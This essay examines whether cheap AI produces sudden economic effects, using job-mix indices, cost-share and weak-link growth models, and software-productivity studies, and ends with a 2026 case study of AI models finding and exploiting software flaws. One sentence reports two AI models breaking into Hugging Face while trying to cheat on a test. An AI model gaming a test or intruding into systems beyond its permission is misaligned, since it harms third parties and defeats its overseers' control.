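The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compares the years since ChatGPT's release with the early years of the personal computer and the internet. It uses a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has moved since a starting date:

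D = ½ × Σ |occupation's share of workers now − its share at the start|

The sum covers all occupations. Halving it avoids counting a worker twice, once for leaving one occupation and once for joining another. An invented town with four groups of workers shows the calculation.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Absolute change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 20% | 17% | 3 |
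| Engineers | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Builders | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 41% | 1 |

The changes add up to 6 points, so D is 3%. At least 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

In the first version of the Yale Budget Lab's study, the job mix had changed slightly faster since November 2022 than in the computer and internet eras, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out (Datamation, 2025, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*). The share of workers in highly exposed occupations had barely changed. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that the job mix had shifted with AI's arrival.

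This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but much weaker evidence about particular groups. The study's researchers wrote for Brookings that their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss a small, contained one. Suppose the occupations most exposed to AI employ 20% of workers, and a tenth of those workers are aged 22 to 25. If employment in that young group fell by 16%, and everyone affected found work in other occupations, D would rise by only about 0.3 points. Ordinary economic changes and sampling error in the household survey behind the index could easily hide a rise that small.

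Friedman, in *AI and jobs*, objects that such tools can't show how the work itself has changed. In the invented town, engineers might have stopped doing calculations, taken a pay cut and begun supervising software, and they would add nothing to D. D also wouldn't change if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, because the shares would stay the same. D can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing anyone's job. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs relative to the industry's trend since 2022. Those jobs are about 0.2% of US employment, and they push D up.

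November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is also a problematic starting date because the models of that time could do little expert work to an acceptable standard. If a task's expert cost did not fall below most users' break-even point until 2026, employers have had only months to respond. Comparing them with employers four years into the computer era may then make AI's effects look slower than they are.

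## How much one cheaper task changes total output

Suppose every builder in a city already uses an AI tool for beam calculations, so slow adoption no longer limits the savings. Removing a wall costs a total of $8,000, including $400 for the calculation. If the calculation became free, the homeowner would still pay $7,600.

### The cost-share limit

Take a task that makes up a share s of a product's total cost. If it becomes k times cheaper and everything else stays the same, the product's cost falls to this fraction of what it was:

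(1 − s) + s ÷ k

Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The table shows how much of the original cost remains.

| Task's share of total cost | Twice as cheap | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
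| 90% | 55% | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |

When a task becomes 100 times cheaper, the product's total cost falls by about 10% if the task made up 10% of that cost, and about ninefold if it made up 90%. The first tenfold fall in the task's cost brings nine tenths of the possible saving. If the task's cost fell 13-fold a year, almost all of the possible saving would come in the first year.

The calculation's share of the cost depends on what counts as the product. It is all of the engineer's bill, 5% of the cost of removing the wall, and about 0.1% of the price of a $400,000 house. If the calculation becomes a hundred times cheaper, the engineer's bill falls by 99%, removing the wall costs about 5% less, and the price of the house barely changes.

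### Hulten's theorem and Fogel's railways

The economist Charles Hulten proved a version of this rule for whole economies in 1978. Hulten's theorem applies to small changes in an efficient economy, where the price of each input matches what it adds to output:

% rise in total output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % rise in industry's productivity

If an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 0.02%. This holds whether the industry sells electricity to every factory or haircuts to the public, because its sales already reflect how much everyone else relies on it.

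The economic historian Robert Fogel used similar reasoning in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) to test whether railways had been indispensable to the United States. He estimated how much more it would have cost to send the goods that railways carried in 1890 by canal, river and wagon. This extra cost is the "social saving" from railways. For farm products, it came to less than 3% of national output. Many people had assumed it would be far larger, perhaps because they compared trains with wagons and overlooked water transport.

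Fogel's method counts freight but leaves out whatever else railways changed. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried to capture more of this in 2016 by estimating how much value farmland would have lost without railways. Their estimate, about 3.2% of national output, was only slightly higher than Fogel's. But Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later found much larger gains in manufacturing once they stopped assuming that the economy was efficient. Many factories had been too small, in that another worker or machine would have added more value than it cost. Railways helped those factories grow, and a calculation based on freight bills misses that gain.

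### Where the share rule fails

Hulten's theorem describes small changes, so it can't be applied in a single step to a hundredfold fall in cost. Suppose a task starts with a 10% share of total cost. If its share stayed at 10% as the task got cheaper, applying the theorem in many small steps would give 58% more output for the same money (100 to the power of 0.1 is 1.58). The cost-share formula gives only 11% more because it assumes that people buy no more of the task as its price falls. The task's share therefore shrinks from 10% to about 0.1%, and later price falls add very little output.

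*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to large changes by tracking how shares of spending move. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its share of spending rises, so each further loss reduces output more than the last. Oil is the standard example. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that rapid rises in the oil price preceded almost all US recessions and seemed to matter far more than the size of the oil industry would suggest. Allowing for changing shares almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

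The same mathematics implies that the gains from making a task abundant are limited. If the task is hard to replace, its share of the economy falls and industries with slower productivity growth take up more of it. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift reduced cumulative US productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Growing demand, by contrast, makes the cost-share formula understate the benefit. Suppose the price of a beam calculation falls from $400 to $25 and the number sold in a city rises from 1,000 a year to 5,000. The formula counts only the saving on the original 1,000, which is $375,000. Fogel's method, which uses the quantities bought after the change, would count $375 on all 5,000, or about $1.9 million. That overstates the benefit, because most of the new customers would never have paid $400. If the highest prices they would have paid are spread evenly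 between $25 and $400, the true benefit is about $1.1 million, three times the formula's figure.

Demand for a task can grow greatly when its price falls. As DNA sequencing became cheaper, the US centres' output grew about 2,600-fold in four years, so a forecast that multiplied the saving per genome by the number of genomes sequenced in 2007 would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

The formula does not capture gains from new uses. A city that has never checked its old roofs after heavy snow spends nothing on such checks, so their share of its costs is zero and so is the predicted saving. If the checks become cheap enough to do every winter, their whole value is a gain that the city's earlier accounts could not have shown.

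### When every step has to work

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold and leaked. The seals were a tiny part of the shuttle's cost. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model after them, in which a product has value only if every step goes right:

expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

V is the value of a perfect product, and each q is the probability that one of the n steps succeeds. If a wall removal has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 60% of the time. Perfecting one step raises that only to 63%, but if one step's success rate falls to 50%, the rate for the whole job falls to 32%.

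The reliability of a cheap task can matter much more than its price. An AI tool that cuts the price of the calculation from $400 to $25 saves the homeowner $375. But if it also adds a 5% chance that the whole $8,000 job must be redone, the expected cost of rework is $400, and the homeowner would be better off paying the engineer.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that harm is easier than benefit in this model, because speeding up one task adds little to output but disrupting one can ruin the whole process. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering might therefore raise output only modestly, yet still let a malicious user do great damage by hacking the financial system.

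Because Kremer's model multiplies the success rates of a job's steps, improving one step is also worth more when the others are more reliable. In a ten-step job, raising one step's success rate from 95% to 100% adds about 3 percentage points to the whole job's success rate if the other nine steps each succeed 95% of the time, and 5 points if they never fail. So if AI improves most of a job, it becomes worth paying more for good work on the part AI can't do.

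### Weak links across an economy

"Weak link" is a broader term for a step that limits the whole because nothing else can easily replace it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of such tasks. Leaving out some constants, their total output is:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, however abundant the rest become. If tasks with a share s of GDP become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of:

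(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

With a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, a machine that did every office job in the country instantly and at no cost would raise the country's output by only about a fifth. With a σ of 0.75, it would more than triple output. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI.

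The 19% estimate also excludes anything the replaced workers would produce in other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation would give about 48%. Retraining them would take years, and some would be less good at their new jobs, such as electrical work, but leaving out their output entirely surely makes the estimate too low for the long run.

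History gives the weak-link view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that a desk computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no lasting change in that rate after electrification, antibiotics or the internet. But growth might have fallen below 2% without computers and other inventions on that scale, in which case they had a large effect even though the rate stayed steady.

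Jones and Tonetti find something similar when they split past US growth into its sources. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines get better at the task much faster than people do. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their subsequent productivity growth, or at least 57% under more cautious assumptions. These estimates are rough because they rely on ChatGPT's judgement of when firms automated each task, but they suggest that bringing machines into new tasks has mattered more than making already automated tasks cheaper.

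### From lines of code to releases

Programming is the best place to test these ideas, because AI has changed it more than most other work and because software projects record each stage. Developers write lines of code in files, then save related changes together as a "commit". A "pull request" is a request to add a set of changes to a project's main code, and someone usually reviews the changes before they are added. A "release" is a packaged version that people can use.

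In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a non-adopter who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI undetected. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) about five to seven months after adoption. The last two columns are additional calculations, which assume that developers' hours didn't change and that the labour needed for each unit had previously been falling by 5% a year.

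| Stage | Output compared with no AI | Fall in labour per unit | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% | 56 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 74% | 27 |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% | 20 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% | 18 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% | 8 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% | 5 |

About three years separated the first of these tools from the last. With those years subtracted, the first four rows would still pass AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off for a discontinuity, and the last two would not. The developers and the tools are the same in every row, so the difference comes from how output is measured. The cost of software would seem to collapse if it were priced by the line, but someone waiting for finished programs would see only a decent improvement.

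The row with the largest change is the least informative, because AI agents tend to write long-winded code. Commits are a better measure, but people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, when they would commit more anyway. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 180% for the AI tools combined.

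The estimated elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25. At that value, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26% if code accounted for half of what that stage needed. The figure for releases may grow, however. It was still rising months after adoption, and it covers only public projects and the minority of developers who had issued releases before.

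The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less sharply on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, has not increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. We can't tell from the data whether these apps are bad or people haven't found them yet. People also want only a limited number of apps on their phones, and coding tools can't change that. The benefits could be larger for software that companies write for their own use, which app store data don't cover.

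*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025, its technology chief gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21 to 44. AI multiplied that average by between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on how much of the company-wide rise it caused.

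The engineers do not seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The number of reversals per developer rose because there were more changes, but it grew more slowly than output.

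Human review couldn't keep pace because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The same imbalance appears when AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them.

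Whether the cost of programming halved at this company depends on what the missing reviews were worth. A flat reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal code that works today but that nobody will understand when it breaks in two years. The study also measures nothing after the pull request, so it doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, argue that the ability to spot such opportunities becomes more valuable when tools replace skill in carrying out work.

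### When machines take over the last bottleneck

People who expect sudden change often reply that bottlenecks only delay it. They say that once machines can also do the last human step, all the delayed gains will come at once.

For a single product, the arithmetic supports their view. Suppose a $400 product takes ten steps costing $40 each, and every year machines cut the cost of one more step to 40 cents.

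| Steps that machines do | Cost of the product | Fall since the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $400 | |
| 1 | $360 | 10% |
| 5 | $202 | 16% |
| 9 | $44 | 48% |
| 10 | $4 | 91% |

Each year's technical advance is the same size, but the last one makes the product 11 times cheaper, a larger factor than the previous nine years combined. Anyone who extrapolated from the first few years would have greatly underestimated the last year's change.

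The table assumes that the last step takes no longer to automate than the first. People usually automate the easy steps first, and what remains may be an engineer's signature that the law requires or a judgement that machines make badly. If the cost of that last step falls by a tenth each year, the final fall in the product's cost will also be gradual. But a bottleneck can also disappear quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review went from rare to routine in about a year, partly because managers accepted less human checking.

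A sudden fall in one product's cost also has a proportionally smaller effect on the cost of a larger job that includes it. If eliminating the last human part of a beam calculation cuts the calculation's cost from $44 to $4, the calculation becomes 11 times cheaper, but the wall removal it is part of, which by then costs about $7,640, becomes only $40 cheaper. The cost of wall removals would fall suddenly only if machines could also knock down walls and lift beams. Total economic output would jump only if machines could do nearly everything, and even then scarce land and raw materials could limit it.

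In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If machines never learn 5% of tasks but become infinitely good at the other 95%, output rises about 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. So the claim that bottlenecks only delay the jump holds in the model only if every bottleneck, however small, is eventually removed.

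Estimates of how long the delay lasts differ. Jones and Tonetti simulate a slow case, in which machines across the economy improve at the rate seen in American business generally, and a fast case, in which they improve at the rate seen in the computer industry. In the slow case, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast case, it nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how much they think weak links limit growth.

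Even the fast case may underestimate how quickly AI improves. It assumes that machines improve at their tasks 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do, but the price of a given AI ability has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. The 2040 forecast could still be right, because an AI system that can write a contract for a fraction of a cent still can't rewire a house. The date depends less on how cheap AI gets than on how soon AI, including robots, can do the remaining tasks.

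Economic growth data won't show until late whether the economy will eventually automate everything. In the slow case, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years either way.

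## A test case: finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026

The effects of cheap AI may take decades to appear in growth figures for a whole economy, but they can appear much sooner in a single kind of expert work. Software security is a good example because few people could do its hardest work, and public databases record many of the flaws they found. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

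A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that somebody could misuse. An exploit is a way of misusing it, for example to crash the program or take over the computer. An attacker needs both, while a defender mainly needs to find and repair flaws. The evidence for a discontinuity in 2026 is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

### Seven months early at building exploits

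Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index, the ECI. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit. The best scores had risen along a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

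Even the bottom of Mythos Preview's range is well above zero, so ordinary scatter is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic had also already announced a break, so Epoch AI didn't have to search a chart for its date. The size of the lead is much less certain, because the trend line covers little more than a year and much of the lead comes from four benchmarks, one of which Anthropic built.

Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because they were looking at results from an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The best models also all scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so the final version had little room to score higher.

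The general ECI shows no comparable jump that spring. Mythos Preview isn't in Epoch AI's September data, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 when the trend for reasoning models was at 162.0. In November, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table converts each score's gap from the trend into time, using the trend's rate of about 14 points a year.

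| Index | Model | Released | Ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 months |
| General | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 weeks |
| General | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 5 months |

Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the 90% range for its trend, so general ability may also have started to rise above trend, about seven months after exploit-building did.

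An index of ability still doesn't measure the cost of expert work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, a fivefold difference takes about seven and a half months to disappear. A buyer willing to pay only the old price might therefore have gotten this ability at about the same time as on the old trend. This assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a task. On a test of web research, Mythos Preview needed about a fifth as many as Opus 4.6, which cancelled out the higher price.

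### The UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos Preview independently in April. One test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

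The size of that advance depends on how you measure it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, 38% more than the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, the next best model. The share of networks taken over rose from none to three in ten.

The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

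AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for these horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

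AISI's tests couldn't measure the margin precisely either. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had set that limit because success rates without one were too high to calculate a time horizon. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated company network in six of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version, but with so few attempts, luck could explain the rise. The later version also finished a second network, which the earlier one had failed to finish, in three of 10 attempts.

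### Did finding flaws get cheaper too?

When Epoch AI did its analysis in June, it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used public records of serious flaws at 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The number of recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later counted about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July, the latter five times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

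Spending on the search jumped at the same time. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started its own programme. May's figure was 3.6 times the baseline, but companies might have found just as many flaws by searching far more code with older models. To separate the effect of better models from that of more spending, somebody would have to give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget.

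Security fixes to the web browser Firefox allow a rough version of that comparison. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. The number rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they used Opus 4.6 with new software to direct the search. In April, Mythos Preview alone accounted for well over 200 fixes. Both the software and the model seem to have mattered, although nobody held effort constant from month to month.

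The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gained much less. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. That makes it a good test of whether Mythos Preview can find flaws that earlier tools missed, but we can't infer much from it about what the model would find in ordinary software.

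Mythos Preview's skill with exploits may have made finding flaws cheaper in a less obvious way. An AI tool's report of a flaw is only a suspicion until somebody checks it. If running the tool costs c per report, checking a report costs v, and a share p of the reports are real, then:

cost of a confirmed flaw = (c + v) ÷ p

Suppose each report of a possible flaw costs $20 to produce and $100 to check. A confirmed flaw then costs $600 if one report in five is real, but $150 if four in five are. Mythos Preview can often show that a flaw is real by building an exploit for it. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. So the cost of the expert work needed to find flaws could have fallen sharply even if earlier models were already good at spotting them.

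### Was it a break?

Much of the argument over Mythos Preview is about which trend to compare it with. Mowshowitz sees no break once you allow for the passage of time and the model's size, since larger models usually do better. But he calls Anthropic's new ability to train a usefully larger model "effectively a trend break". There is a similar dispute about the model's general ability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored above the trend line for earlier Claude models. Ramez Naam replied that Claude had merely gone from trailing OpenAI's models to narrowly leading them. Mowshowitz thinks earlier Claudes are the right comparison, because whatever held down their scores should have held down Mythos Preview's too.

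In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the new abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, the company that had announced a leap. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

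That is good evidence about programming, but Meserole's evidence on software flaws is weaker. An AI system found one previously unknown flaw in a 2024 contest, and Google's system had found about 20 by August 2025. Growth at that rate would give roughly 150 by April 2026, while Anthropic reported thousands. But these counts come from different teams with very different budgets, so they barely form a trend.

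The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that scores on one hacking benchmark had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Alexander argues that a badly chosen test can make steady progress look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about emergent abilities.

The most quoted comparison from April may be an example of this. Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for a version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview produced 181. If an exploit took ten steps that all had to work, and both models had the same number of tries, a 57% higher success rate at each step would produce that 90-fold difference. Mowshowitz replies to Alexander that the tasks above the threshold are sometimes the ones that matter, in which case the effect is sudden even if the ability improves gradually.

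Philip Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also calls it a "dangerous threshold effect". Fox argues that risk had been building for years while people dismissed it as a matter of benchmarks, and that this view sounded reasonable until it was no longer true. Fox adds that if progress was on trend, that only shows how steep the trend is.

Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, guessed that things were "probably not as bad as they say" and cited similar doubts from the security researcher Heidy Khlaaf. An unnamed security expert told Marcus that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. Marcus still took the risk seriously and wanted governments to oversee such releases, partly because the public can't tell a real warning from marketing. AISI's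 tests have since answered some of these doubts, since its staff ran the model themselves and watched it work without human help.

Wiblin told viewers in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, but later withdrew the claim. A model that can find serious flaws in many systems can't necessarily combine those flaws into a complete break-in, and iPhones in particular are very hard to attack remotely. Wiblin thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities, but that those abilities still called for a major response.

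I think the index is enough to show that exploit-building ability jumped relative to its recent trend. A larger, more expensive model probably accounts for part of the jump. Mowshowitz and Fox are also right that crossing a threshold can matter even if the trend hasn't broken.

### Did later models return to the old trend?

At the old rate, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. If progress had stopped in April, Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend would have been gone by then, but progress clearly continued. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the hardest simulated network the institute had built, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they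 completed.

The cost of a typical successful run also fell, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the time it took fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending this network either and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do.

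The change from no successes to all successes could have happened without another break in the trend. If the length of task that models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow 2.8-fold between April and November, which could be enough to turn failure into success on a single network. The results rule out a long pause after April. They don't show whether progress returned to its old rate, starting from a higher level, or has been faster ever since, because AISI has published no Zero Energy results for Mythos Preview and the older tests are too easy to distinguish between the newest models.

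### Flaws, repairs and attacks by December

By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000 in 2026. If the extra flaws had been too obscure to interest attackers, or if attackers had been too busy to use more of them, the share should have fallen by about half. The 2026 figure may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

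Repairs have not kept up with discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list showed 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software. About 4% had therefore been fixed, although some repairs may not have reached the list yet. Large companies can do much better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security.

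For a small project, a jump in discoveries creates a steadily growing backlog. Suppose its maintainers receive five reports a month and fix five. If reports rise 3.6-fold to 18 a month and the maintainers still fix five, the backlog grows by 13 a month. After a year, 156 flaws are waiting, and a newly reported one will wait more than two and a half years to be fixed.

Attackers won't take that long to get similar tools. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares the best downloadable model with the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart describe a controlled test in which a downloadable model built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that advances in open-weight models matter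 more than whether Mythos Preview was exceptional.

Attacks increased in the autumn. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026).

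A week after calling the attacks familiar, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements would support very different headlines, but they are compatible because the first is about what attackers were doing and the second is about what the best models can do.

### Which of the four premises hold

The earlier argument that a fall in cost leads to a sudden effect had four premises, and the support for them differs between defenders and attackers. The first is that the cost of expert work fell far below its trend. This is likely for exploits, because ability jumped and recent runs cost little, but there is no earlier series of costs for the same tasks to compare with. For finding flaws, it is plausible but unproven because spending surged.

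The second is that cost was holding back use. It evidently was for defenders, who found several times as many flaws once they had better models and somebody else was paying. It is doubtful for attackers. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not increased, probably because years-old ones still worked. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* adds that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software, and that many succeeded with stolen passwords and other valid logins. Criminals who can log in this way would save little from cheaper exploits.

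The third premise, quick uptake, held for the organisations in Project Glasswing, which had the model from the day it was announced, but attackers had to wait for access. AISI found that the best open model in June was about as good at short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 had been in February, before Mythos Preview. The autumn rise in attacks may therefore owe more to older abilities becoming cheap and widely available than to April's jump. However, a serious attack doesn't need many users. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human attacker, while trying to cheat on a test.

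Whether later steps limit the effect of finding more flaws depends on which effect is being measured. Recording a flaw takes little further work once it is found, so the number of recorded flaws jumped within weeks. Making software safer also requires repairing the flaws, and repairs are the bottleneck. To do more harm, attackers must get past ordinary defences, which the NCSC says would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw.

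The repair bottleneck might not last. Mowshowitz discusses a model by Jacob Gloudemans in which fast repairs eventually make everyone safer, because attackers can no longer save up exploits. Mowshowitz doubts two of its assumptions, that important targets will be well defended and that the supply of flaws is limited. Curl's results give some support to the second, since a strong new AI model found only one minor flaw in curl. But most software has had nothing like curl's years of checking, and its maintainers have only about half a year before models as capable as today's best closed ones are free to download.
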